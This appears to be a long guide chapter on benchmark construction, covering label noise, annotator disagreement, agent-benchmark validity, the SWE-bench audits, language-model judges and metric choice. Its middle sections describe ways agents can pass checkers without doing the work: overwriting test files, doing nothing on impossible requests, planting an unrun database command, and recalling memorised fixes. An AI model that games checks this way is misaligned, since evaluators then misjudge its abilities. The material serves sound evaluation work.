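| Language model as judge | Computing time for every answer | Compare its verdicts with people's |

Test programs take little effort to run but can take a lot of work to write. Bercovich reports that some Terminal-Bench tasks took an author and a reviewer well over forty hours. Bercovich wants reviewers who could solve the task themselves, because other reviewers can tidy up a task without noticing that the idea behind it is wrong.

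### How wrong labels change scores

Suppose a share $e$ of a benchmark's yes-or-no labels are wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with which items a system finds hard. A system with true accuracy $a$ then gets a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

Measured accuracy is the share of items where the system's answer and the label are both right, plus the share where both are wrong and happen to match. With 5% wrong labels, a perfect system scores 95%. Systems with true accuracies of 98% and 96% score 93.2% and 91.4%, so their order stays the same and the gap narrows only from 2 percentage points to 1.8.

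Errors that affect systems unevenly do more damage. The insurer's stratified sample has 500 recorded frauds and 1,500 recorded honest claims. Suppose 30 of the "honest" claims are really frauds that nobody suspected, so 1.5% of the labels are wrong. Here are two more invented models:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 1,970 correctly labelled claims | 1,820 | 1,825 |
| Unsuspected frauds caught, out of 30 | 20 | 5 |
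| True accuracy | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy according to the records | 91.5% | 92.5% |

Model C is better than model D, but it scores one point lower on the benchmark because catching an unsuspected fraud counts as a false alarm and missing one counts as a correct answer.

### One label per item or several

A builder who can collect 3,000 labels could label 3,000 items once each, or follow the usual advice and label 1,000 items three times each, then take the majority vote. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that single labels are preferable for finding the better of two classifiers on a yes-or-no question, if the total number of labels is large enough.

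If each label is right with probability $q$, the measured gap between the classifiers is on average $2q-1$ times the true gap. At $q = 0.8$, 60% of the gap remains. A majority of three labels is right with probability $3q^2 - 2q^3$, or 89.6%, which preserves 79% of the gap. Voting therefore makes the measured gap larger by a factor of

$$\frac{2(3q^2 - 2q^3) - 1}{2q - 1} = 1 + 2q(1-q)$$

which is 1.32 here and can never exceed 1.5. But having three times as many items shrinks the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, so the extra items help more. If the true gap is 2 points and the classifiers disagree on 10% of the items, 3,000 single labels put them in the right order about 98% of the time, and 1,000 triple labels about 94%.

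This comparison makes the result plausible but relies on an approximation. The full proof uses Cramér's theorem, which describes how fast the probability of a wrong ranking falls as a sample grows. The proof covers only large budgets. For smaller budgets, Dorner and Hardt computed the exact probabilities for more than four billion combinations of values, and single labels consistently did best.

The result has several conditions:

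- The builder wants a ranking rather than an accurate score. At $q = 0.8$, a classifier that is right on 90% of the items scores only 74% with single labels.
- Unlabelled items cost very little.
- Annotators are right more often than not on every item, and their errors don't favour the worse classifier.
- There are only two classes. Dorner and Hardt leave the case of more classes open, along with cleverer schemes such as buying a third label only when the first two differ.

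The insurer's records don't meet the third condition, because they are wrong in exactly the cases where model C does well. Asking more handlers probably wouldn't help, since they would all read the same unsuspicious file. Even when the conditions hold, Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels for each item in a small sample, to improve the instructions and the choice of annotators.

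Bercovich gives seemingly opposite advice, that most benchmarks would be better with fewer but better tasks, though both can be right. A new Terminal-Bench task can take a week of expert work, and adding tasks doesn't average out the errors, because a faulty test program makes the same mistake every time.

### When annotators disagree for good reasons

Dorner and Hardt define the right label as the one that most of the annotator population would choose. This definition hides important disagreement on questions where reasonable people differ, such as whether a comment is offensive. Aroyo and Welty argued in 2013 that benchmarks should record such disagreement instead of removing it by majority vote.

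One way to do so is to store a distribution of labels for each item. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) averages the labels from a pool of $M$ voters:

$$\bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_k^{(j)}$$

Here $p_k^{(j)}$ is the probability that voter $j$ gives to class $k$, which is 1 or 0 if the voter picks a single label. $\bar{p}_k$ is the chance that a randomly chosen voter from the pool would pick class $k$. Suppose ten claims handlers read about an inflated bill, and six think the customer lied while four think it was a mistake. A majority vote gives the label "fraud", while the distribution gives 0.6 for fraud and 0.4 for mistake. Under the distribution, a system that answers "fraud" could score 0.6 of a point.

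Averaging labels makes sense only when annotators understand the question and the evidence but still judge the case differently. Whether a crash was staged is a matter of fact, so claims handlers who disagree about it are missing evidence or have misread the file. If clearer instructions remove the disagreement, the question was probably ambiguous. The distribution of labels also depends on who the annotators are, and customers might judge the inflated bill differently from claims handlers. Where privacy allows, builders can publish each annotator's labels so that users can decide whether to average them and whose to include. Users can't recover the individual labels from a published majority.

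### Task validity and outcome validity

Agent benchmarks rarely have a label to compare with. A program usually inspects what the agent has done, such as the code it wrote or the booking it changed. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, separate two conditions that such a test must meet:

- Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. An agent that finds the insurer's verdict in a forgotten folder can pass without detecting any fraud.
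- Outcome validity means that the checker reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. A checker that searches a report for the word "fraud" would accept "no sign of fraud" as an accusation.

The team studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks and earlier reports of faults, and turned what it learned into a checklist. It then applied the checklist to ten of them: SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, MLE-bench, Cybench, GAIA, tau-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The team measured the effect of several faults:

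| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| tau-bench (airline customer service) | On impossible requests, leaving everything unchanged counts as success | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (programs for graphics chips) | Tests vary the input numbers, but not their arrangement | Correctness is about 31 points too high |
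| WebArena (using websites) | The checker ignores irrelevant extra text, and a model judge accepts empty answers | Scores are 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score is 28 points too low |

The do-nothing agent beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35% on the same airline tasks. The GPT-4o agent may have correctly recognised some requests as impossible, so its score was not necessarily 38 points too high. Similarly, the SWE-Lancer figure is what an agent could gain by cheating, not what any agent did gain. The KernelBench estimate is more direct evidence of inflated results because it comes from re-examining programs that an AI system had written. For OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks (28%) were broken, so the estimate is the largest error that fault could cause.

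Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause whenever a guess is correct and learns from the delay. The checker looked only for a pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing the command somewhere it would never run. This flaw had raised measured performance by 32.5%. In another attack, the agent had to make a website contact a forbidden server, but agents could pass by contacting that server directly. The team noticed this flaw because agents passed suspiciously often in trial runs. Fixing it cut success rates by 10%.

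Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, which selected 82 tasks from 6,627 candidates in 54 benchmarks, found that a task no leading agent can solve is often broken rather than hard. Running a reference solution first catches many broken tasks, as long as the solution uses only the information that the agent gets.

### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

The tasks in SWE-bench come from problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code, and its repair must pass tests that it can't see. Some tests, which come from the developers' repair, check that the problem is gone. Others check that the model's repair hasn't broken anything. In the original 2023 version, some tests rejected correct repairs and some reports were too vague. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and released 500 of them as a subset in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*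 (2024).

Many errors remained. Some tests were too lenient: Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis in which agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks without a correct repair, and they report that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result. Others were too strict. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% had serious faults:

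- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra work that the description didn't ask for. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

OpenAI chose tasks that were more likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the others are sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the leading score was already 80.9%.

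Models still passed some of these tasks, which suggested contamination. This was OpenAI's other reason for no longer reporting scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, yet GPT-5.2's reasoning included the parameter's name and the software version that introduced it. Overly strict tests therefore favor models that remember the original fix.

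OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By July 2026 OpenAI had audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated them, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

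The true number could be higher, because the other 445 tasks got only the automated check. OpenAI has an interest in how benchmarks score its models, but an independent audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The two estimates are compatible, since OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too lenient. Some broken tasks can still be passed, though. A top score of 80.3% would be hard to reach without passing some of the tasks with unfair tests or instructions, perhaps by guessing or remembering what the developers had in mind.

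According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The research group Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but still runs 484 of its tasks, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models, because developers write a project's tests to check one particular repair, not every correct one.

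### Failures that were successes

Computer-use agents operate websites and desktop programs by clicking and typing, so they can often finish a task correctly in several ways. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures.

Two language models read the record of each run, including its screenshots, and decided whether the agent had really failed. Two groups of people, who couldn't see the models' verdicts, then reviewed 104 of the runs: all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 on which they agreed. The final labels for the other 46 runs are based only on the models' judgments.

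| Benchmark | Failures examined | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the checker rejected the list. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. Some AssistantBench runs ended at a search engine that was not working or at a CAPTCHA.

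The 95% interval for the overall error rate is 10.4% to 22.0%, and the samples for individual benchmarks are too small to rank them. If the overall rate applied to an agent that scored 60%, accepting the correct work that was marked as failed would add about 4 points. But Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures. Some recorded successes are probably wrong too, so the audit can't show whether scores are too low on balance.

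### A shortcut that passed the checker

*How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman, 2026), published by the AI company Hugging Face, includes a worked example of how to test a checker before using it. The example uses an adapted Terminal-Bench task about graphene, a form of carbon. The agent gets a Raman spectrum, which records how the material scatters laser light, and has to fit a curve to each peak and calculate a ratio that indicates how many defects the sample has.

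They also tried a script that skipped the fitting and read off the peak heights. *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean account of the guide, reports that the script got the expected ratio in all eight tasks. A checker that tested only the ratio would have given the script full marks, so the team added a check on the fitted values for each peak.

Whether the script counts as cheating depends on the task. If a laboratory needs only the ratio, the script is adequate, and it would pass under Bercovich's rule of grading outcomes rather than methods. But this task required fitted peaks, so the added check is fair. The eight spectra were also synthetic, and reading off heights may work less well on real spectra with noisy or overlapping peaks.

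The same example shows why builders should read the records of failed runs. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 times. In 11 of those runs it produced no results file, and in the other two it produced a wrong fit, so the 13 failures are weak evidence that it was bad at fitting peaks.

### Checking a language model that acts as judge

A language model can grade answers that no simple program could, but its grades need checking like any other label. Zhu and colleagues recommend a pilot study to measure the model's accuracy, its consistency when grading the same answer and its agreement with people. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, also recommends control submissions, for which the builders already know the right grade. These could include a correct answer, an empty one and a confident wrong one.

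A high agreement rate can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the others. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, 122 of the 150 failures were genuine. A judge that called every failure genuine would have matched the final labels 81% of the time without finding a single error. The statistic $\kappa$ corrects for chance agreement.

The audit's two model judges agreed with each other on 92.7% of the runs, with a $\kappa$ of 0.71. On the 104 runs that people also reviewed, the judges agreed with the human groups 76% to 82% of the time, but $\kappa$ was only 0.19 to 0.32. Between the two human groups, $\kappa$ was 0.59. The reviewed runs included every one on which the judges disagreed, so agreement with people is probably higher on ordinary runs. But because two judges can make the same mistake, their agreement can't replace a comparison with people.

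A judge's results also depend on the evidence it is given. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one judge found 8 cases in which correct work had been rejected, instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. Judges can also flag too many problems. Bercovich describes one that flagged a task's instructions as insufficient because a test assumed that a person was less than three metres tall.

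Suppose the insurer also wants written reasons for each fraud alert and uses a language model to check whether they are sound. If 95% of the reasons are sound, a random sample of 100 contains only about five bad ones, too few to show whether the model can spot them. The insurer should have people grade extra examples of doubtful reasons and report how often the model accepts bad reasons separately from how often it rejects good ones.

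## Choosing a metric

A metric is the formula that turns a system's answers into a score. Even when every label is right, a poorly chosen metric can rank a useless system above a useful one. In research on detecting anomalies in time series, a popular metric gave random numbers higher scores than the output of leading methods.

Suppose a model catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 2% of honest claims. On the insurer's 100,000 past claims, the results are:

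| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent (1,000) | 800 true positives (TP) | 200 false negatives (FN) |
| Honest (99,000) | 1,980 false positives (FP) | 97,020 true negatives (TN) |

The model's accuracy is 97.8%. A model that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99%.

### Seven metrics and what they leave out

| Metric | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $\frac{TP+TN}{n}$ | Which kind of error the model made |
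| Precision ($P$) | $\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$ | Missed frauds |
| Recall ($R$) | $\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$ | False alarms |
| F1 | $\frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$ | True negatives, and any difference in cost between the two errors |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUROC) | $\Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \frac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-)$ | Prevalence, and the threshold in actual use |
| Average precision | $\sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})P_k$ | The threshold in actual use |
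| Expected calibration error | $\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n} \lvert \bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b \rvert$ | Whether the model can tell frauds from honest claims |

The model above has a precision of 28.8%, so fewer than three in ten of its alarms are right. Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.42. F1 stays close to the lower of the two, so a model that flags every claim, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 1%, has an F1 of only 0.02.

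The last three metrics use a score for each claim, such as a probability of fraud. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the expression in the table, where $s^+$ is the score of a random fraud and $s^-$ is the score of a random honest claim. To compute average precision, evaluators go through the claims from most to least suspicious. $P_k$ and $R_k$ are the precision and recall at the $k$-th threshold, so the sum is the mean of the precision values at the points where the list reaches another fraud.

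To measure calibration error, evaluators group claims into bins by predicted probability and compare each bin's average prediction with its actual share of frauds. If a model gives 100 claims a 90% chance of fraud and 60 of them are fraudulent, that bin is off by 30 percentage points. But if 1% of all claims are fraudulent, a model that gives every claim a 1% chance of fraud has zero calibration error, even though it can't separate fraudulent claims from legitimate ones. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for fraud, 0 otherwise), penalises both this failure and poor calibration.

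### The effect of prevalence

Prevalence is the share of items that belong to the class of interest, here fraud. If $\pi$ is the prevalence, $R$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$P = \frac{R\pi}{R\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The same model can therefore have very different precision on two test sets, even if it treats frauds and honest claims in exactly the same way on both:

| Metric | 1% fraud | 50% fraud |
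|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 97.8% | 89.0% |
| Precision | 28.8% | 97.6% |
| F1 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Average precision | 0.23 | 0.88 |

(The last two rows assume that the model only answers yes or no.)

A half-and-half test set is convenient to build, but an F1 of 0.88 would mislead an insurer that has to pay for 1,980 pointless investigations. The stratified sample has the same problem if the insurer doesn't apply the weights it used for accuracy, because the model's F1 would then be 0.86.

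AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, so it avoids the problem and is useful for comparing models across datasets. But it can be high even when most alarms are false. In *The Elephant in the Room*, a benchmark paper on time-series anomalies, Liu and Paparrizos (2024) point out that only a small part of the ROC curve matters when anomalies are rare. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the insurer would have 19,800 false alarms, so the model's performance there is irrelevant to it. Average precision is usually more informative for rare classes, as long as the test set has a realistic prevalence.

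### Letting the costs of errors decide

F1 treats a missed fraud and a false alarm as equally bad, and few real users would agree. Suppose a missed fraud costs the insurer $5,000 more than a caught one, and a false alarm costs $100 of an investigator's time. Compare the model above with a stricter one that catches 60% of frauds and flags 0.2% of honest claims:

| | First model | Stricter model |
|---|---|---|
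| Missed frauds | 200 | 400 |
| False alarms | 1,980 | 198 |
| Precision | 28.8% | 75.2% |
| F1 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Cost of errors | $1,198,000 | $2,019,800 |

The stricter model has a much better F1 but costs the insurer over $800,000 more. It misses 200 more frauds and raises 1,782 fewer false alarms, so it would be the better choice only if a missed fraud cost less than about nine times as much as a false alarm.

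Costs also determine the threshold. If a claim has a probability $p$ of being fraudulent, the insurer should flag it when the expected cost of ignoring it is higher than that of a false alarm, which means when

$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

With these costs, the threshold is about 2%. The rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, so an insurer that plans to use it should also report calibration error.

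Agreeing on the costs is difficult. False alarms also delay honest customers and put them under suspicion, and the insurer may not count that harm. When users have different costs, builders can report the results at several thresholds and give the cost ratio at which one model overtakes another. If the limit is staff time, for example if investigators can open only 1,000 files a year, the natural metric is the number of frauds among the 1,000 most suspicious claims.

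### Scoring open-ended output

When a system writes text or code, there is no table of true and false positives from which to compute a metric. Exact match, which GSM8K uses, suits short answers with only one correct form.

Overlap scores count the words or phrases that an output shares with a reference text. BLEU, from machine translation, mainly measures a kind of precision, and ROUGE, from summarisation, was designed to measure recall. Suppose the reference is "the claim is fraudulent". The output "the claim is not fraudulent" contains all four reference words and one extra, so its word-level F1 is 0.89. The output "this customer lied" shares no words with the reference and scores 0.

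Researchers have known about such failures for decades. In the review by Dhar and colleagues, 90 of the 192 papers from language-processing venues are about metrics, compared with 12 of the 65 from the rest of machine learning. Several of the papers on metrics found that overlap scores agree poorly with people's judgments of quality. One complaint is that researchers keep using familiar metrics out of habit.

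For code, a common metric is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts passes the tests. Evaluators generate $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ contains at least one of those:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct programs out of 20, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is 76%. Pass@10 is relevant if the user has tests that can pick out a correct program. Someone asking for legal advice usually can't tell which of ten answers is right, so pass@10 would greatly overstate how useful the model is. For an agent that must work every time, a better metric is the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, ten in a row succeed only 35% of the time.

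A rubric score is the sum of a grader's marks on several criteria. A good answer can score well in any wording, but the score depends on the grader. In *CARE-MH*, Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) re-ran a benchmark of mental-health advice with newer language models as judges, because the original judges were no longer available. The new judges gave lower marks to the same answers, with the largest drops for qualities like empathy and active listening and a smaller drop for safety. A rubric score is therefore hard to interpret without the name and version of the judge.

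### When steady improvement looks sudden

Exact match can also distort the picture of progress. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of $L$ tokens right with probability $p^L$. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
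|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong tokens | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of an exact match | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 90.4% |

As language models get larger, the number of wrong tokens in their answers falls steadily, while exact match, which requires every token to be right, stays near zero and then rises sharply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposes this difference between metrics as an explanation for "emergent abilities", skills that small models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly have.

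"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make a model's improvement look sudden. GPT-3 models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly as they got larger, but scoring the same answers by the number of wrong tokens instead of by exact match made the improvement smooth. A larger set of test questions also showed that even the small models got some sums exactly right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives 1 or 0. Part of that share may reflect how many tasks use those metrics. But for Google's LaMDA models, switching from the multiple-choice score to the Brier score removed the jumps on the same tasks.

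There are three main replies:

- Some jumps remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models during training and tested them on MMLU and C-Eval, another collection of exam questions. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve only when the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level.
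- Chance in training can matter as well as the metric. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained to add numbers from different random starting points fell into separate clusters, some much better than others, even under a continuous error measure.
- The test for a jump may be too strict. Schaeffer and colleagues partly relied on a score that divides the total gain by the typical step from one model size to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the threshold, even though the last step is clearly a jump.

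The mirage argument explains the arithmetic results well and gives good reason to distrust any sudden rise in exact match on long answers, but the replies show that it doesn't explain every jump. An all-or-nothing metric can also be the right choice, as with bank transfers, where a single wrong digit makes the transfer wrong. In such cases, exact match shows when a model becomes useful, and a continuous metric shows earlier that it is getting close. Benchmark builders can avoid most of the confusion by reporting both.

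### How random scores won at anomaly detection

Companies monitor their servers by recording figures such as page views every minute. An anomaly detector gives each minute a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A fault can last for hours, so the ground truth marks whole segments of time as anomalous.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications*, noted that the people who run these applications don't need an alarm for every minute of a fault, as long as one comes soon after it starts. They therefore adopted a rule, now known as point adjustment, that counts a whole anomalous segment as detected if the detector flags any point in it. Points outside these segments are still scored individually.

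Their example has ten points and two anomalous segments of three points each. The detector flags two points in the first segment, none in the second and two normal points. Plain precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/6, so F1 is 0.40. Adjustment counts all three points of the first segment as detected, which raises precision to 3/5, recall to 3/6 and F1 to 0.55. The team also reported how long each detector took to flag an anomaly. But the adjusted score became a standard in the field, and some later papers reported it without plain F1.

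The rule has a serious flaw when segments are long. Suppose a detector ignores the data and flags each point at random with probability 1%. It hits a segment of 500 points at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{500} = 99.3\%$$

so adjusted recall is 99.3%. Only 1% of normal points become false alarms. If 10% of all points are anomalous, adjusted precision is 92% and adjusted F1 is 0.95. Without adjustment, the same alarms have an F1 of 0.02.

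Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, showed that this happens on real benchmarks. They compared random scores with seven published methods on five datasets, choosing the threshold that gave each detector its best result:

| Dataset | Adjusted F1, best of seven methods | Adjusted F1, random scores | Plain F1, best of seven methods | Plain F1, random scores | Plain F1, untrained network |
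|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.935 | 0.969 | 0.810 | 0.216 | 0.789 |
| WADI (water supply) | 0.855 | 0.965 | 0.570 | 0.109 | 0.331 |
| MSL (spacecraft) | 0.927 | 0.931 | 0.217 | 0.190 | 0.236 |
| SMAP (spacecraft) | 0.942 | 0.961 | 0.333 | 0.227 | 0.229 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.944 | 0.804 | 0.529 | 0.080 | 0.466 |

Random scores beat all seven methods on four of the five datasets. SMD was the exception because its anomalies are rarer and shorter, about 90 points on average, so random alarms are more likely to miss them.

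The last column suggests that some of the field's progress was also an illusion. On several datasets, an untrained neural network with random weights got a better plain F1 than most of the published methods. The paper says that one method, GDN, beat the untrained baselines on every dataset, but in its own results GDN scored slightly below them on MSL. Plain F1 is a harsh standard because some points inside a labelled segment look normal, but if a method can't beat an untrained network, its results don't show that training helped.

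### What replaced point adjustment

Kim and colleagues proposed PA%K, which adjusts a segment only if the detector flags more than K% of it. To avoid choosing K, researchers can calculate F1 for every K from 0 to 100 and take the area under the curve. On SWaT, that area was 0.88 for a trained network and 0.41 for random scores.

When one alarm per fault is enough, *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) instead recommends the composite F-score, which combines recall over segments with precision over single points. The random detector above still finds 99.3% of the segments, but only 10% of its alarms are right, so its score drops from 0.95 to 0.18. One alarm still counts as finding a fault, but a single lucky alarm no longer gets credit for hundreds of correct ones.

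Liu and Paparrizos recommend VUS-PR, after comparing metrics on a cleaned collection of 1,070 time series. It gives partial credit to alarms just outside a labelled segment, since the exact start and end of a fault are often uncertain. *LEAP* (2026) writes it as

$$\text{VUS-PR} = \frac{1}{2\ell}\int_0^{2\ell} \text{AUC-PR}(w)\,dw$$

where AUC-PR$(w)$ is the area under the precision-recall curve with a buffer of width $w$ around each segment, and $\ell$ depends on the length of the series' main cycle. Under their new benchmark, Liu and Paparrizos found that simple statistical methods often did better than neural networks.

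To find out if the replacements can be fooled too, Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, ran detectors with no skill on 250 time series. A metric failed on a series if one of these detectors reached 90% of the best score of six real ones. Lyu also varied how many attempts the no-skill side got before reporting its best:

| Metric | Failures with 1 attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
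| Affiliation F1 (distance in time between alarms and anomalies) | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K (K = 50) | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

With only one attempt, all the replacement metrics work reasonably well. With many attempts, VUS-ROC and VUS-PR differ because anomalous points are rare. Each series has a single anomaly, which typically covers 0.34% of the points. The ROC area of random scores therefore varies widely around its average, and the best of 41 attempts can look excellent. The precision-recall area stays close to the proportion of anomalous points, so picking the best attempt gains little. The six real detectors are fairly simple, and stronger ones would probably be harder to match.

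VUS-PR also has drawbacks. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) criticises it for using the same buffer widths for every anomaly, and reports that computing VUS for 32 detectors on 870 series took over seven and a half hours. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* examines 37 alternative metrics.

Papers still report point-adjusted F1 even though point adjustment has been refuted. In July 2026, *Detecting the Undetectable* listed adjusted F1 among three "widely adopted" metrics, though with a warning and a PA%K score beside it. In October, *LEAP* used VUS-PR as its main metric but kept adjusted F1 for comparison with earlier work. Anyone who proposes a new metric should test it with random scores, which takes a few minutes and would have exposed the problem with point adjustment in 2018.

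### Combining several scores

Most benchmarks report an average over classes, tasks or datasets, and there are several ways to take it. A micro-average pools all items, so large groups count more. A macro-average first calculates a score for each group and then gives every group the same weight:

$$\text{micro} = \frac{\sum_g c_g}{\sum_g n_g}, \qquad \text{macro} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g \frac{c_g}{n_g}$$

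Here $c_g$ is the number of correct answers in group $g$, $n_g$ is the number of items in it, and $G$ is the number of groups. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 frauds are in car claims and 100 in home claims, and a model catches 765 of the car frauds and 35 of the home frauds. Its micro-averaged recall is 80%, but its macro-average is 60%, because it catches 85% of the car frauds and only 35% of the home frauds. The micro-average is right for estimating how many frauds the insurer will catch, but the macro-average is better if the insurer wants a model that works for every type of claim.

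The choice can also decide which system wins. Suppose the fraud benchmark tests three sub-abilities separately, and three invented systems get these scores:

| | Matching photos (100 items) | Knowing repair costs (100 items) | Spotting contradictions (800 items) | Mean of tasks | Pooled items | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 90% | 70% | 70% | **76.7%** | 72.0% | 2.00 |
| System Y | 60% | 72% | 74% | 68.7% | 72.4% | **1.67** |
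| System Z | 50% | 60% | 80% | 63.3% | **75.0%** | 2.33 |

Each system wins under a different rule. X has the highest mean because of its large lead on photos. Z wins when all items count equally, since 80% of them are about contradictions. Y has the best mean rank because it never comes last, and ranks don't reflect the size of a lead.

Under mean ranks, adding weak systems to a many-task benchmark can also reorder the top systems. For example, adding two systems that score 80% and 75% on photos and 10% on everything else pushes Y from second to fourth place on photos. Y's mean rank worsens to 2.33 while X's stays at 2.00, so X now leads Y, although neither system's answers have changed.

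*Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports both the average VUS-PR over all series and the average rank per dataset. In their benchmark, Liu and Paparrizos took fewer series from the largest datasets so that a method couldn't come out ahead just by doing well on one of them. When Sprigler and colleagues had the same answers marked in the style of three benchmarks, GPT-4o came first under one and Gemini 2.5 Flash under the other two.

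Scores from different tasks may not be on the same scale. Guessing gets 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and about 0% on a test with free-form answers. Builders can correct for this by subtracting the chance score and dividing by the difference between a perfect score and the chance score, so that 40% on the multiple-choice test becomes 20%.

Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* calls it a very bad idea to avoid this problem by not averaging at all, because researchers are much more likely to use a benchmark that gives them a single number. This is a sound point about adoption, and builders can still publish the separate scores as well. They should choose the averaging rule before they see any results, and explain which use of the systems it represents. Otherwise, a developer can pick whichever rule favours its own system.

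### Metrics Reloaded

Researchers in medical imaging have turned the choice of metric into a procedure. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) begins with the properties of the problem instead of the metrics that a field is used to. The user first assigns the problem to one of four categories:

- Image-level classification: does this scan show a tumour?
- Semantic segmentation: which pixels belong to tumours?
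- Object detection: where are the individual tumours?
- Instance segmentation: which pixels belong to which tumour?

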